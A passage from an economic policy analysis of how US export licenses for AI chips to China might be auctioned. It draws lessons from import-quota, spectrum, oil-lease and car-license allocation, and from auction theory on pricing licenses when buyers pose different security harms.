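The auctions also affected how the government removed the quotas. It had hoped to use the bids to set replacement tariffs. It never did so directly, but it usually abolished quotas first where bids were low, since a low bid showed that the quota was protecting very little. This gave domestic producers a reason to bid high and keep their protection, though the gap between auction and resale prices suggests that few did. By 1992 the government had ended import licensing altogether.

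Australia auctioned import quotas in the same decade, also as a step toward tariffs. Foreign sellers took part, including New Zealand manufacturers, who had to bid for their share of the Australian market after a clothing trade arrangement between the two countries collapsed in 1980. Australia took deposits to keep out frivolous bidders. *Do security deposit rates matter*, a study based on the records of a middleman who traded the licenses, found that the deposits may have caused losses in the resale market. That is a reason to choose their size carefully, but New Zealand's experience suggests that having none is worse.

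### Swiss wine, ham and meat

*Learning from Financial Markets* (Joerin and Lengwiler 2004) describes how Switzerland tried three methods of allocating import quotas for white wine within a few years. Until 1995, importers got quotas according to their past imports, and they came to see them as a right. In January 1996 the government switched to first come, first served. A few large firms had trucks ready and used up the whole year's quota in the first week, much of it on low-quality wine. Producers overseas were too far away to compete.

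The government then auctioned the quota to anyone resident in Switzerland:

| Auction | Quota (hectoliters) | Average winning bid per hectoliter | Lowest winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 160,000 | 89 francs | 51 francs |
| 2000 | 190,000 | 33 francs | 18 francs |

At those averages, revenue fell from about 14 million francs to about 6 million. Joerin and Lengwiler found no sign of collusion and argue that the auctions didn't make wine more expensive, because importers had already been charging the scarcity price. In 2001 the government merged the white wine quota into a larger quota for all wine, which importers didn't fill.

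For Parma ham, no bidder could take more than 15 percent of the quota. In 1999 the licenses cleared at 632 francs per 100 kilograms. Established importers outbid the retailers, who lacked contacts in Italy, but the retailers kept bidding. Joerin and Lengwiler think this competition stopped the established firms from getting the licenses for much less.

For meat, an industry body called Proviande instead recommended how much to import and divided the quotas among its members, in proportion to the meat and cattle they bought from Swiss farmers. Two associations handled all pork and veal imports. Joerin and Lengwiler wanted to auction these quotas too, and to let the government sell fewer licenses after seeing the bids, so that a small group that bid low would get less meat.

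The market for AI chips looks more like the Swiss market for pork than the one for wine, which had about 500 importers. A few large Chinese companies have placed most of the orders for H200s, and Nvidia makes most of the chips. Quota auctions were rare even in farming, where governments auctioned only 42 of the 1,379 comparable import quotas in 2000.

### Hong Kong and China as exporters

Hong Kong's position in the 1980s was closer to that of the United States today, because it was limiting its own exports. Its government gave exporters free textile quotas and let them trade the quotas, so the market price showed what a quota was worth. *The Multifiber Arrangement and the Management of International Textile Trade* (Grennes 1989) gives the example of a shirt that sells for $13 in Hong Kong and for $15, after shipping and tariffs, in the United States. An exporter would pay up to $2 for the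 right to ship it to America.

Grennes cites estimates that textile quotas on sales to the United States gave foreign suppliers $1.8 billion to $3.8 billion in rent in 1986, though many exporting countries would have been better off without the quotas because they could have sold more. A Hong Kong firm that couldn't use its quota profitably could sell it to one that could. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service argues that this kind of resale achieves most of the efficiency of an auction, so a government can decide separately who should get the money.

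In the 2000s, China auctioned some of its export quotas for raw materials such as bauxite, fluorspar and silicon carbide, until the World Trade Organization ruled against the quotas. Through these auctions, the Chinese government took quota rent from its own companies, as the US government would if it auctioned licenses to Nvidia and AMD. But many Chinese companies mined or processed these materials and competed in the auctions, while a US chip auction would have two serious bidders, one much larger than the other.

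## Running the auction, with lessons from spectrum and oil leases

The best-documented license auctions in the United States sell the right to use radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry phone calls and broadcasts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has run them since 1994. Before that it used two other methods, the first of which was much like the way BIS decides chip exports.

### From hearings to lotteries to auctions

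For most of the 20th century, when several applicants wanted the same frequencies, the FCC held a comparative hearing and chose among them under a loose "public interest" standard. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 Congressional Budget Office study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore, explains that as applicants multiplied, the standard gave officials no way to separate claims of equal merit. According to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, the FCC received nearly 200 applications for cellular phone licenses in the early 1980s and judged them on a handful of points, chiefly coverage. RCR Wireless reports elsewhere that the Los Angeles license went to a company that proposed 24 cells rather than 23.

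Congress allowed lotteries for spectrum licenses in 1982, on the theory that it didn't matter which qualified applicant won. Nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licenses followed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Details and Delays Bog Down FCC Bid to Try New Auction System* described lotteries open to anyone "from AT&T to Al's Deli," whose winners could sell their licenses to phone companies. Some winners made tens of millions of dollars this way. The economist Paul Milgrom, who helped design the later auctions, blames the lotteries for delaying nationwide mobile service, because phone companies had to buy up scattered licenses from speculators. Penn State's auction researchers quote his account.

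Economists had suggested selling the licenses decades earlier. Leo Herzel did so in 1951 and Ronald Coase in 1959, but Congress didn't authorize auctions until 1993, according to Hazlett (1995), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. Coase argued that frequencies are scarce in the same way as land, and that a price can decide who uses them. The first auction, in July 1994, raised $617 million from ten nationwide paging licenses. Auctions also turned out to be faster, according to FCC figures in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*:

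| Method | Average days from application to license |
|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 720 |
| Lottery | 412 |
| Auction | 233 |

Speed is a weak reason to auction chip licenses. BIS had only 21 applications to review, and it approved Tencent's chips within 143 days of Nvidia's filing. The stronger parallel with spectrum licensing is that the January 2026 rule, like the old public interest standard, doesn't specify how officials should choose among applicants who all qualify.

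Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, also argue that auctions waste less money than hearings. Applicants in a hearing improve their chances by paying lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, and that money is wasted whoever wins. Bidders in an auction improve their chances by bidding more, and the government can spend the proceeds on something else. Kwerel and Strack worked for the FCC, so they had some stake in the auction program.

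But the FCC could mostly ignore who won. One phone company's signal interferes with its neighbors about as much as another's would, while the harm from a chip depends heavily on who buys it. The government would therefore need to conduct a security review before auctioning chip licenses.

The FCC still auctions spectrum. Its authority to do so lapsed in 2023, but Congress has since restored it and ordered the agency to sell at least 800 megahertz by 2034, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*. In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 mobile licenses for $3.57 billion. Seventeen companies qualified to bid, and seven won licenses after 72 rounds. The agency plans to auction another 160 megahertz starting on April 27, 2027, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction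 Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) calls it the first auction of new mobile spectrum since 2022, because the June sale consisted of licenses left over from an earlier auction.

### Auctioned and negotiated oil leases in Texas

Texas oil leases come closer to a controlled test than the spectrum record, which can't show how hearings would have turned out for the same licenses. The state owns the oil and gas under land that it once set aside to fund schools. On some parcels it auctions the drilling lease, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. On others, a 1919 law lets the surface owner negotiate with oil companies on the state's behalf and keep half the proceeds. Lawmakers settled which parcels fell under which system nearly a century before fracking made them valuable, so the division didn't depend on the parcels' fracking prospects.

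Covert and Sweeney (2022), in *Relinquishing Riches*, compared more than 1,500 leases from 2004 to 2016, matching auctioned and negotiated ones from the same small area and about the same time:

- Auctioned leases brought up-front payments at least 55 percent larger.
- They later produced 40 percent more oil and gas.
- The average negotiated lease would have earned $185,000 more up front at auction.
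- Counting royalties, auctions raised total payments by about $341,000 per lease.

Covert and Sweeney found that parcels under the two systems were equally likely to be under lease at any time, so the gap doesn't seem to come from auctions failing to lease the poorer parcels. The gap also appears when the same company took both kinds of lease, so auctions seem to match parcels with well-suited companies as well as attract better companies.

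The surface owners kept only half of what they negotiated, which may have weakened their bargaining. Owners with more land and experience did better, but still raised much less than the auctions did. BIS officials keep nothing and don't bargain over price, so if anything I expect the revenue gap to be larger for chip licenses.

The market for drilling leases also had many competitors. The largest producer in Texas pumped only 7 percent of the state's oil in 2020, while Nvidia makes most of the licensed chips and a few Chinese companies order most of them.

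The result on output applies least well to chip exports. When a better-matched company got more oil out of a parcel, Texas collected royalties on the extra oil. If Alibaba gets more use out of an H200 than BYD would, the United States earns nothing from the extra use and may not want it.

Auctions don't always do better than other ways of selling. Covert and Sweeney cite research in which a sequential sale of timber did better than an auction with simultaneous bids, and other research that found little difference between the two in corporate takeovers. Covert told Chicago Booth that the company that values a lease most may not bother to bid if working out the lease's value costs money.

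### One more bidder or better bargaining

In 1996 the economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved that an ascending auction with no reserve price and one extra bidder earns more on average than any procedure the seller could devise without that bidder, including a negotiation or an auction with a well-chosen reserve price.

Suppose the value each buyer places on a license is equally likely to be anything from zero to $10,000, and the government loses nothing by selling. With one buyer, the government does best by setting a price of $5,000, which the buyer has a 50% chance of accepting, so revenue averages $2,500. With two buyers and no reserve price, bidding stops at the lower of their two values, which averages $3,333.

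| Buyers | Best possible negotiation | Plain auction with one more buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,500 | $3,333 |
| 2 | $4,167 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $5,313 | $6,000 |

The proof assumes that bidders don't collude, that they care only about their average profit, and that their values come from the same range. It also assumes that every bidder, including the extra one, would pay at least what the sale costs the seller, and, roughly, that the revenue from serving one more buyer falls steadily as the price comes down.

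Chip licenses fit two of these conditions poorly. If the second buyer's value is never above $2,000, then on average the plain auction earns only $933, while naming a price to the first buyer alone earns $2,500. AMD bidding against Nvidia might be such a case. And if a chip sale does $5,000 of security harm, the government does not want to add a buyer who would pay only $3,000.

Where buyers are similar and acceptable, though, the advice is useful. Officials would do better to spend a month clearing another buyer than to spend it refining the price. The early spectrum sales fit this. Bazelon and colleagues report how many times over the bidders' deposits covered the licenses on offer, which is a crude measure of competition:

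| Mobile phone auction | Coverage by deposits | Winning bids | Price per person per megahertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B blocks | 1.9 times | $7.7 billion | $0.51 |
| C block | 6.7 times | $10.2 billion | $1.35 |
| D, E and F blocks | 1.7 times | $2.5 billion | $0.33 |

Easy credit inflated the C block price. Adjusting for it lowers the price to about $0.80 to $1.10 but doesn't change the order. For comparison, Chinese companies requested 3.9 times as many chips as the 879,868 approved, based on totals in Inquisitr. Those requests were free to make, so the real ratio is probably lower.

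### Deciding who may bid

A chip auction would start with a list of approved bidders, and officials would have to determine who controls each bidder before bidding begins. In the FCC's 2014 spectrum auction, two small companies backed by the satellite television firm Dish claimed small-business discounts worth about $3.3 billion. The FCC decided only after the auction that Dish controlled them both. It refused the discounts, and the companies gave up 197 licenses. In June 2026, the FCC resold 200 licenses from the 2014 auction.

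For chips, the equivalent questions would be whether Tencent's subsidiaries count as Tencent, and whether a server assembler with empty offices is a real company. Officials should also decide early whether bidders may team up. The FCC let potential competitors do so before the A and B block auction, which is one reason so few of them took part.

### Sealed or ascending bids

In a sealed-bid auction, each company submits its bids once, and they stay secret until the end. In an ascending auction, the price rises in rounds. A clock auction, which is a type of ascending auction, would suit identical chip licenses best. The auctioneer names a price, bidders say how many licenses they want, and the price rises until demand fits the supply. In 2021, the FCC sold 4,041 of 4,060 interchangeable spectrum blocks for over $21.8 billion in the clock phase of an auction, according to TelecomLead's *FCC*.

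Rising prices let bidders learn from one another, which helps when nobody is sure what a license is worth. They also let bidders signal to one another through their bids. In a 1996–97 FCC auction, US West and McLeod were competing for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been winning. Most bids were in round thousands, so McLeod could read the last three digits as a warning, and it stopped bidding for Rochester. The FCC later made bidders choose from preset amounts.

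A German auction in 1999 ended even faster. Ten blocks of spectrum were for sale, and each new bid had to be at least 10 percent above the last. Mannesmann opened at 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Deutsche Telekom's mobile company raised the bid on the cheaper five by the required 10 percent, to 20 million, and didn't bid on the rest, so each company won five blocks.

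With so few serious bidders for chips, sealed bids look safer. But they could leave a company planning a cluster of 40,000 chips with only 15,000, which it may have no use for. Officials could let each bidder state a minimum quantity and receive nothing if it wins less.

Sealing the bids won't help if the bidders agree on them beforehand. The FCC forbids bidders to discuss their bids and can punish American companies that do. A US agency would probably struggle to enforce such a rule against five companies in China, especially since Beijing already decides which chips may enter and could tell each company what to offer.

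### What the winners pay

In the five-buyer example, the cap is 100,000 licenses and the chip price stays at $30,000. (A dominant seller could take most of the auction revenue by raising its price.) If each company bids its true license value for every chip it wants, A wins 40,000 licenses, B wins 30,000, and C wins the remaining 30,000, although it bid for 40,000.

In a uniform-price auction, every winner pays the same price, often the highest losing bid. Here that is C's $7,000 bid for the 10,000 licenses it didn't get. The government collects $700 million for licenses worth $990 million to the winners.

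Under this rule a large bidder can gain by asking for less. If A asks for only 30,000, then A, B and C together want exactly 100,000, and the highest losing bid is D's $4,000. A gives up 10,000 chips but pays $3,000 less for each of the others. B or C could do the same:

| Who asks for 10,000 fewer | Price | Revenue | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Total license value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
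| Nobody | $7,000 | $700 million | $200 million | $90 million | 0 | $990 million |
| A | $4,000 | $400 million | $240 million | $180 million | $120 million | $940 million |
| B | $4,000 | $400 million | $320 million | $120 million | $120 million | $960 million |
| C | $4,000 | $400 million | $320 million | $180 million | $90 million | $990 million |

C's case is the most worrying. It wins 30,000 licenses either way, so asking for 30,000 instead of 40,000 loses it nothing and raises its gain from zero to $90 million. A and B would each prefer that another bidder cut its request, but one of the three probably will, so the $700 million is closer to a maximum than a forecast.

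In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. New Zealand's import license auctions worked this way, and the Texas lease auctions still do. Companies have no reason to bid their full value, which would bring the government the whole $990 million. Instead, each tries to guess the clearing price and bid slightly above it. If they all guess well, revenue is again about $700 million. If A guesses badly and bids $5,500 while C bids $6,000, C gets all 40,000 of its chips and A gets only 30,000, although A values them much more. C's trick of asking for fewer chips no longer works, because it doesn't lower the price C pays for the chips it wins. But pay-as-bid rewards companies that are good at predicting their rivals' bids, which favors the largest.

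### Reserve prices and limits on one buyer

A reserve price limits the damage from both collusion and cut-back bids. In the example, A gains from asking for 30,000 only if the reserve is below about $5,330, and B gains from cutting back only if it is below $5,500. At a reserve of $6,000, C would still gain from cutting back, but revenue would fall only to $600 million. The government would get the same amount if all five companies colluded perfectly, since the reserve is the least they can pay. If the reserve is above $7,000, C drops out and licenses go unsold, so the official still has to guess the right price, as with a fixed fee. But guessing too low loses less revenue than it would with a fixed fee, because the bids can still push the price up.

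The European auctions of third-generation (3G) mobile licenses in 2000 show how much revenue a government can lose by setting a low reserve price when few companies bid. Britain offered five licenses when it had four established phone companies, so at least one newcomer was sure to win. Thirteen companies bid, and the government raised £22.5 billion, or about 650 euros per resident. The Netherlands also offered five licenses, but it had five established companies. Only one newcomer bid seriously, and the sale raised about 170 euros per resident. In Switzerland, the number of interested companies fell from nine to four, partly through joint bids, and there were four licenses. The companies paid roughly the reserve price, 20 euros per resident.

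Officials might also limit how many licenses one buyer can win, as the Trump administration considered doing with a cap of 75,000 H200s per company. A limit stops one company from buying up the supply to keep it from rivals. It also lowers the price. With a limit of 30,000 in the example, A, B and C each win 30,000, D takes the last 10,000, and the price falls to $4,000. A pays less, just as if it had cut its own bid, and total license value drops to $910 million.

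Bidders will also try to get around a limit. In 1991 the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers admitted evading the US Treasury's 35 percent limit per bidder in bond auctions by submitting bids in customers' names without their permission. A Chinese buyer could evade a limit on chip licenses through an affiliate that American investigators can't easily examine. But without a tight limit, one bidder can dominate. In the June 2026 spectrum sale, Verizon's bidding unit won 82 of the 200 licenses and accounted for 89 percent of the money, according to the FCC's *Bidder Summary* (2026).

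### Deposits and deadlines

The FCC's worst failure came from letting winners pay later. It reserved the C block for small businesses, which had to pay 10 percent by the time they got their licenses and only interest for the next six years. NextWave, a new company, bid $4.6 billion for licenses covering 104 million people and filed for bankruptcy in 1998, still owing most of the price. The FCC canceled its licenses and resold them in 2001 for about $16 billion, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred the cancellation. Much of the spectrum went unused for years during the litigation.

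Easy terms encourage this because a bidder can walk away if the license loses value. Suppose a license is equally likely to end up worth $50 or $150, so it's worth $100 on average. A bidder that pays 10 percent now and can abandon the rest would offer up to $136:

- If the value is $150: it pays the full $136 and gains $14
- If the value is $50: it walks away and loses its $14 deposit

With a 50 percent deposit, the most the bidder would offer falls to $100. Such overbidding hurts careful bidders as well as the government, because they lose to reckless bidders that never pay.

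In the 2026 sale, the FCC required down payments by July 13 and full payment by July 27, about five weeks after bidding ended (FCC, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes*, 2026). A chip auction should be at least as strict, because an American court can do little to collect from a bankrupt company in Shenzhen. BIS could withhold the license until the Treasury has received full payment.

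Deadlines for use matter more for chips than for spectrum because chips lose value faster. The licenses that Dish's partners gave up went unused for more than a decade and still sold for billions, according to Inside Towers' *AWS-3 Auction Concludes with All 200 Licenses Sold*. A license to export an H200 would be nearly worthless after ten years. Officials could sell 25,000 licenses every three months instead of 100,000 once a year, have each batch expire after about six months, and add any lapsed licenses to a later sale. But companies that bid against each other four times a year would learn each other's habits, and could retaliate in one sale against whoever bid too aggressively in the last.

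If China didn't approve a chip import before the deadline for using the export license, the company would lose its money through no fault of its own, and bidders would lower their offers to account for that risk. If the US government refunded the money instead, a company that regretted its bid would only need Chinese officials to refuse the import to get its money back.

### Proposals to auction chip licenses

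Nobody seems to have published a proposal to auction export licenses for AI chips. Several authors have proposed caps, but most don't say how to allocate licenses under them.

In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) estimate that the ratio of American to Chinese computing power is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and would let exports bring it to about 8 or 9 to 1. They would also match the quality of the exported chips to the best that China makes in quantity. They estimate that the January 2026 rule could allow as many as 2 million sales. They don't say which Chinese companies should get the chips under their cap, or whether anyone should pay.

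The closest proposal to an auction plan concerns the training of AI models. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical regulator that caps the computing power used for high-stakes training runs and lets developers trade allowances. Developers with weaker safeguards would need more allowances for the same amount of computing power. Bornstein and Bedi's cap-and-trade scheme also applies to AI developers and is meant to reward efficiency.

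The lack of proposals is understandable. People who want fewer chips in China mostly don't want to design a better way to sell them, and chipmakers would rather not pay for licenses that officials now issue without an auction. US law on charging for exports may discourage others.

Officials setting a cap would need to know how badly Chinese companies need American chips, and the companies' bids in an auction would be some evidence of this. Phillips-Robins and Tan note that estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips to about 800,000, and a cap based on the wrong estimate could be far too loose or too tight. If the clearing price fell from $7,000 to $1,000 within a year, Huawei might be catching up. But the bidders might also have learned to ask for less, or Beijing might have told them to, so officials would want to check the price against other evidence before changing the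 cap.

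## Allocating when some buyers pose more risk than others

An auction gives licenses to whoever will pay the most, and with AI chips that may be whoever would do the most harm with them. A Chinese weapons laboratory has few other ways to get good chips and has a state budget, so it might outbid a shopping site. This is the best argument against auctioning chip licenses, but nobody knows how often dangerous buyers would win, since the big internet companies also have plenty of money and may plan less dangerous uses.

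Suppose each chip in the five-buyer example does a different amount of security harm depending on who buys it. The harm figures are invented, like the license values:

| Buyer | Chips wanted | License value per chip | Harm per chip | Value less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| B | 30,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| C | 40,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
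| D | 30,000 | $4,000 | $500 | $3,500 |
| E | 20,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

A plain auction of 100,000 licenses still gives A 40,000 and B and C 30,000 each. The licenses are worth $990 million to them, but the chips do $450 million of harm, of which A causes $360 million. The net benefit is $540 million. Among the other four companies, the higher bidder is also the better customer after subtracting harm. A is the exception because it bids only $2,000 more per chip than B but causes $7,000 more harm.

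### Getting paid not to sell

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. Several countries probably wanted to buy weapons or fissile material from it. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but badly wanted nobody else to have them. Ukraine agreed to give the weapons up and in 1994 received $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million toward dismantling them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller in this position can make the most money.

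In their model the seller has one item. Each buyer places a value on it, and each also suffers a loss if somebody else gets it, which depends on who that is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country X would pay $100 million for the weapons and country Y would pay $80 million:

| If the weapons go to | Loss to the United States | Loss to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| X | $300 million | $200 million |
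| Y | $150 million | $250 million |

The seller does best by keeping the weapons and charging the United States $300 million and Russia $250 million. It gets them to pay by announcing in advance what it will do if either refuses. If the United States won't pay, the weapons go to X, and if Russia won't pay, they go to Y. Each power pays up to its worst fear, and the seller collects $550 million, far more than X would have offered. A sale makes sense only if the item is worth more to the winner than the losses it causes everyone else:

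- Revenue = the sum of everyone's worst fears + the largest value of (winner's value − losses to the others), or zero if that is negative

In a more realistic version, only the buyer knows what the item is worth to it and how much harm it would do. The seller could ask about the harm, but the harm falls on other people, so a buyer loses nothing by answering falsely. If reporting low harm improved a buyer's chances, every buyer would report it. Jehiel and colleagues prove that in any scheme where buyers answer honestly, a buyer's chance of winning can't depend on the harm it reports. The applications from Nvidia and AMD are a small illustration, since all of them rated the risk of diversion as "low".

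The paper's numerical example has two buyers. Rescaled to dollars, each is equally likely to value the item at anything from zero to $10,000, and each would harm the other by between zero and $10,000 if it got the item. Without the harm, the seller's best minimum price is $5,000, and it earns $4,167 on average. With the harm, the best minimum price rises to $7,500, so the seller sells less often. But it also collects at least $3,750 from each buyer, even one with no chance of winning, because if a buyer refuses to take part, its rival gets the item. Revenue averages about $11,100, more than the item could be worth to either buyer.

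Some of this fits chips well. The harm depends on who gets them, and nobody can avoid it by staying out of the sale. Chinese companies also lose when a competitor gets chips, so Alibaba might bid more to keep them from Tencent. Its bid would then overstate the value it would get from using the chips.

The most important difference from the model is that the main victim of a chip sale is the government that licenses it. If the United States declines to sell, it avoids the harm itself and has no other main victim to charge. It could in theory charge Japan or India for keeping chips out of China, but it would have to threaten to supply their rival if they refused, and the damage to its alliances would surely outweigh the payments. The model also requires a seller that can stick to its announcements, and the United States reversed its own ban on the H20 after about three months. Finally, the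 model has a single item that goes to one buyer or to nobody, while a government with 100,000 licenses can refuse A and still sell to B.

### Car licenses in Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing and Shanghai both limit the number of new cars they license. Since January 2011, Beijing has allocated about 20,000 licenses a month by lottery, and winners can't transfer them. By the end of 2013, the odds of winning had fallen to one in a hundred. Shanghai auctions about 10,000 licenses a month, and in March 2013 the average bid passed 92,000 yuan, more than the price of many small cars.

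People who would pay the most for a car license tend to be richer, drive more and buy cars that burn more fuel. An auction should therefore cause more traffic and pollution than a lottery for the same number of cars. Auctioning chip licenses raises the same worry, that the highest bidders may pose more risk. *Better Lucky Than Rich?* (Li 2014) measured whether the added harm from cars outweighs the benefit of giving licenses to the people who value them most.

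Beijing's lottery doesn't show what anyone would pay, and Shanghai's auction format encourages people to bid less than a license is worth to them. Li instead estimated the demand for new cars from monthly sales of 1,769 models in four cities between 2008 and 2012. Two of the cities, Nanjing and Tianjin, had no limits, and sales there had moved in step with Beijing's before 2011, so Li used them to estimate what Beijing's sales would have been without the lottery. Li also used surveys of car buyers' incomes to estimate how much the value of a license varied between households. As a check, the model predicted that Shanghai's licenses would clear at 53,020 yuan in 2012, and the lowest winning bid was 52,800.

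For the side effects, Li used a travel survey in which the poorest households with cars drove about 15,300 kilometers a year and the richest 25,100. An outside estimate put the cost to everyone else at 0.85 yuan per kilometer, mostly from congestion and air pollution. Over 15 years of driving, the 259,800 licenses that Beijing issued in 2012 come out like this:

| | Lottery | Auction |
|---|---|---|
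| Value to the license holders | 5.39 billion yuan | 48.35 billion yuan |
| Cost to everyone else | 33.02 billion yuan | 40.21 billion yuan |
| Net | −27.63 billion yuan | 8.13 billion yuan |

These figures come from a draft, which puts the lottery's cost to society at nearly 36 billion yuan. In Li's final version, published in 2018, that cost is 30 billion yuan and an auction would have raised nearly 20 billion.

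By the draft's estimates, an auction winner does about 22 percent more harm than a lottery winner but gets nine times as much value from the license. Even without counting the drivers' gains, an official would still prefer the auction, because its revenue of about 21 billion yuan exceeds the 7 billion of extra harm. Reducing the number of licenses helped more than choosing the holders at random. Li estimates that the best quota was about 125,600, roughly half the actual one, and that an auction at that level would have cut the harm to 20.87 billion yuan.

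Chip buyers could easily differ by far more than 22 percent. In the five-buyer example, A's chips do four and a half times as much harm as B's. Even so, a lottery would do worse there than a plain auction. If each company got 62.5 percent of its request, the result net of harm would be $466 million, compared with $540 million from the auction. The lottery would do better only if A's chips did more than about $14,000 of harm each. At that point they would do more harm than they were worth to A, so the sensible policy would be to sell A none.

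### Barring a buyer or charging it for the harm

Officials could bar A. The licenses then go to B, C and D, which together want exactly 100,000. Harm falls to $115 million and the result net of harm rises to $585 million. But the highest losing bid is now E's $2,000, so the government collects only $200 million.

Alternatively, officials could let A bid and subtract each company's harm from its bid. Before the auction they announce a harm charge for every approved buyer, then rank the bids after the subtraction. Each winner pays the highest losing adjusted bid plus its own harm charge. A's bid of $12,000 counts as $3,000, so it loses to D's $3,500 and sets the price for the others:

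- B: $3,000 + $2,000 = $5,000 per license
- C: $3,000 + $1,000 = $4,000
- D: $3,000 + $500 = $3,500

The same companies win as when officials bar A, but revenue is $415 million, because A still competes and keeps the price up.

| Method | Winners | Harm | Value less harm | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain auction | A, B, C | $450 million | $540 million | $700 million |
| A barred | B, C, D | $115 million | $585 million | $200 million |
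| Harm charges | B, C, D | $115 million | $585 million | $415 million |
| Harm charges, with A's harm put at $5,000 | A, B, C | $450 million | $540 million | $890 million |

If officials leave out the buyers' gains and count only revenue less harm, the plain auction yields $250 million, harm charges yield $300 million, and barring A yields only $85 million. (The seller's profit is the same in each case, since it sells 100,000 chips at $30,000 each.) A reserve price just under $4,000 would largely fix the low result for barring A, because D would still buy and revenue would be nearly $400 million.

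Like a fee equal to the security harm, harm charges block any sale whose harm exceeds its value to the buyer, even when licenses are left over.

### What happens when the harm figure is wrong

How well harm charges work depends on how accurately officials estimate the harm. If officials put A's harm at $5,000 instead of $9,000, A's adjusted bid is $7,000, second only to B's. The allocation is then the same as in the plain auction, and the result net of harm drops back to $540 million.

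| Harm that officials assign to A | Licenses A wins | Value less true harm |
|---|---|---|
| Above $8,500 | 0 | $585 million |
| $6,000 to $8,500 | 30,000 | $570 million |
| Below $6,000 | 40,000 | $540 million |

The mistake would be hard to notice because revenue more than doubles, to $890 million. A pays $11,000 per license, and its stronger bid raises the price for B and C. Even after subtracting the true harm, the government seems to do better, with $440 million instead of $300 million. But if A were much more dangerous than anyone thought, with a true harm of $20,000 per chip, revenue less harm would be zero, compared with $200 million if officials had got the figure right.

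Screening out the wrong company is worse than not screening. If officials barred B and let A bid, the result net of harm would be $430 million, compared with $540 million for an auction open to everyone.

An auction therefore moves official judgment to the screening stage, where someone still has to decide how dangerous A is, much as licensing officers do when they read its application today. That decision would rest on no better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that it is very hard to verify a buyer's intentions inside China, since chips can move after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries. A also has a strong reason to lobby for a lower harm charge, because once it is winning 40,000 licenses, each $1,000 off the charge saves it $40 million.

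The auction does reduce how much officials have to get right. B would win its licenses with any harm charge up to $7,000, and C with any up to $4,000, so the charge needs to be precise only for companies near the cutoff, here A and D. Officials could put most of their effort into those companies, whereas in case-by-case review they also have to decide how many chips each acceptable company deserves. For buyers whose possible harm is enormous and unknowable, such as a nuclear weapons institute, any dollar figure would be a guess, and a ban is simpler.

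### Conditions that lower the harm

Jehiel and colleagues assumed that the seller can't write a contract that limits the harm a buyer will do. If it can, even partly, it may not have to choose between an unrestricted sale to A and barring A. Suppose A accepts inspections and limits on its use of the chips, which cut its harm from $9,000 to $4,000 and make a license worth $1,500 less to it. The best allocation is then 40,000 licenses for A and 30,000 each for B and C, which gives $680 million net of harm, compared with $585 million if A is barred. Selling to A under these restrictions is better than barring it only if they cut its harm below $7,000.

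A ban also needs checks to enforce it. D values a chip license at $4,000 and A at $12,000, so if A couldn't get one, D could pass its chips to A and the two could split a gain of up to $8,000 per chip. If D passed on all 30,000, the harm would rise from $115 million to $370 million. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through universities and through middlemen in Southeast Asia.

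*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, distinguishes checks on where a chip is, who is using it, and what it is doing. Location is the easiest to check. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 400 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can take the chip offline, but the missing reply is a warning sign. Faking the reply is much harder, because it probably means extracting a secret key from each chip.

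The cost and feasibility of location verification are in dispute. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown's CSET in September 2026, calls the cost feasible "but non-trivial". It expects the checks to produce useful leads on smuggling, but says their weaknesses have had too little scrutiny and recommends combining them with physical inspections. The chip industry's trade association has called the idea potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him otherwise in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

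Location checks help least with licensed sales to China. They can show that a chip sold to a Malaysian company has ended up in Shenzhen. But Tencent's H200s are supposed to be in China, and a method accurate only to within tens or hundreds of miles can't distinguish Tencent's data center from a military laboratory across town. It also can't show what Tencent does with the chips it keeps in its data center.

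Other features would directly limit how a chip can be used. A chip could need a renewable digital license to keep running at full speed, or have slow connections to other chips so that it is poor at training large models. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes using such features as an incentive. Companies in some riskier countries could buy 200 H100-class chips a year without a license, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features. The proposal would have amended the AI Diffusion Rule, which no longer exists, but the idea doesn't depend on that rule. The paper's author, Tao Burga, would not extend the incentive to China, where the state could put serious effort into defeating the features. Some of the features also still need years of research.

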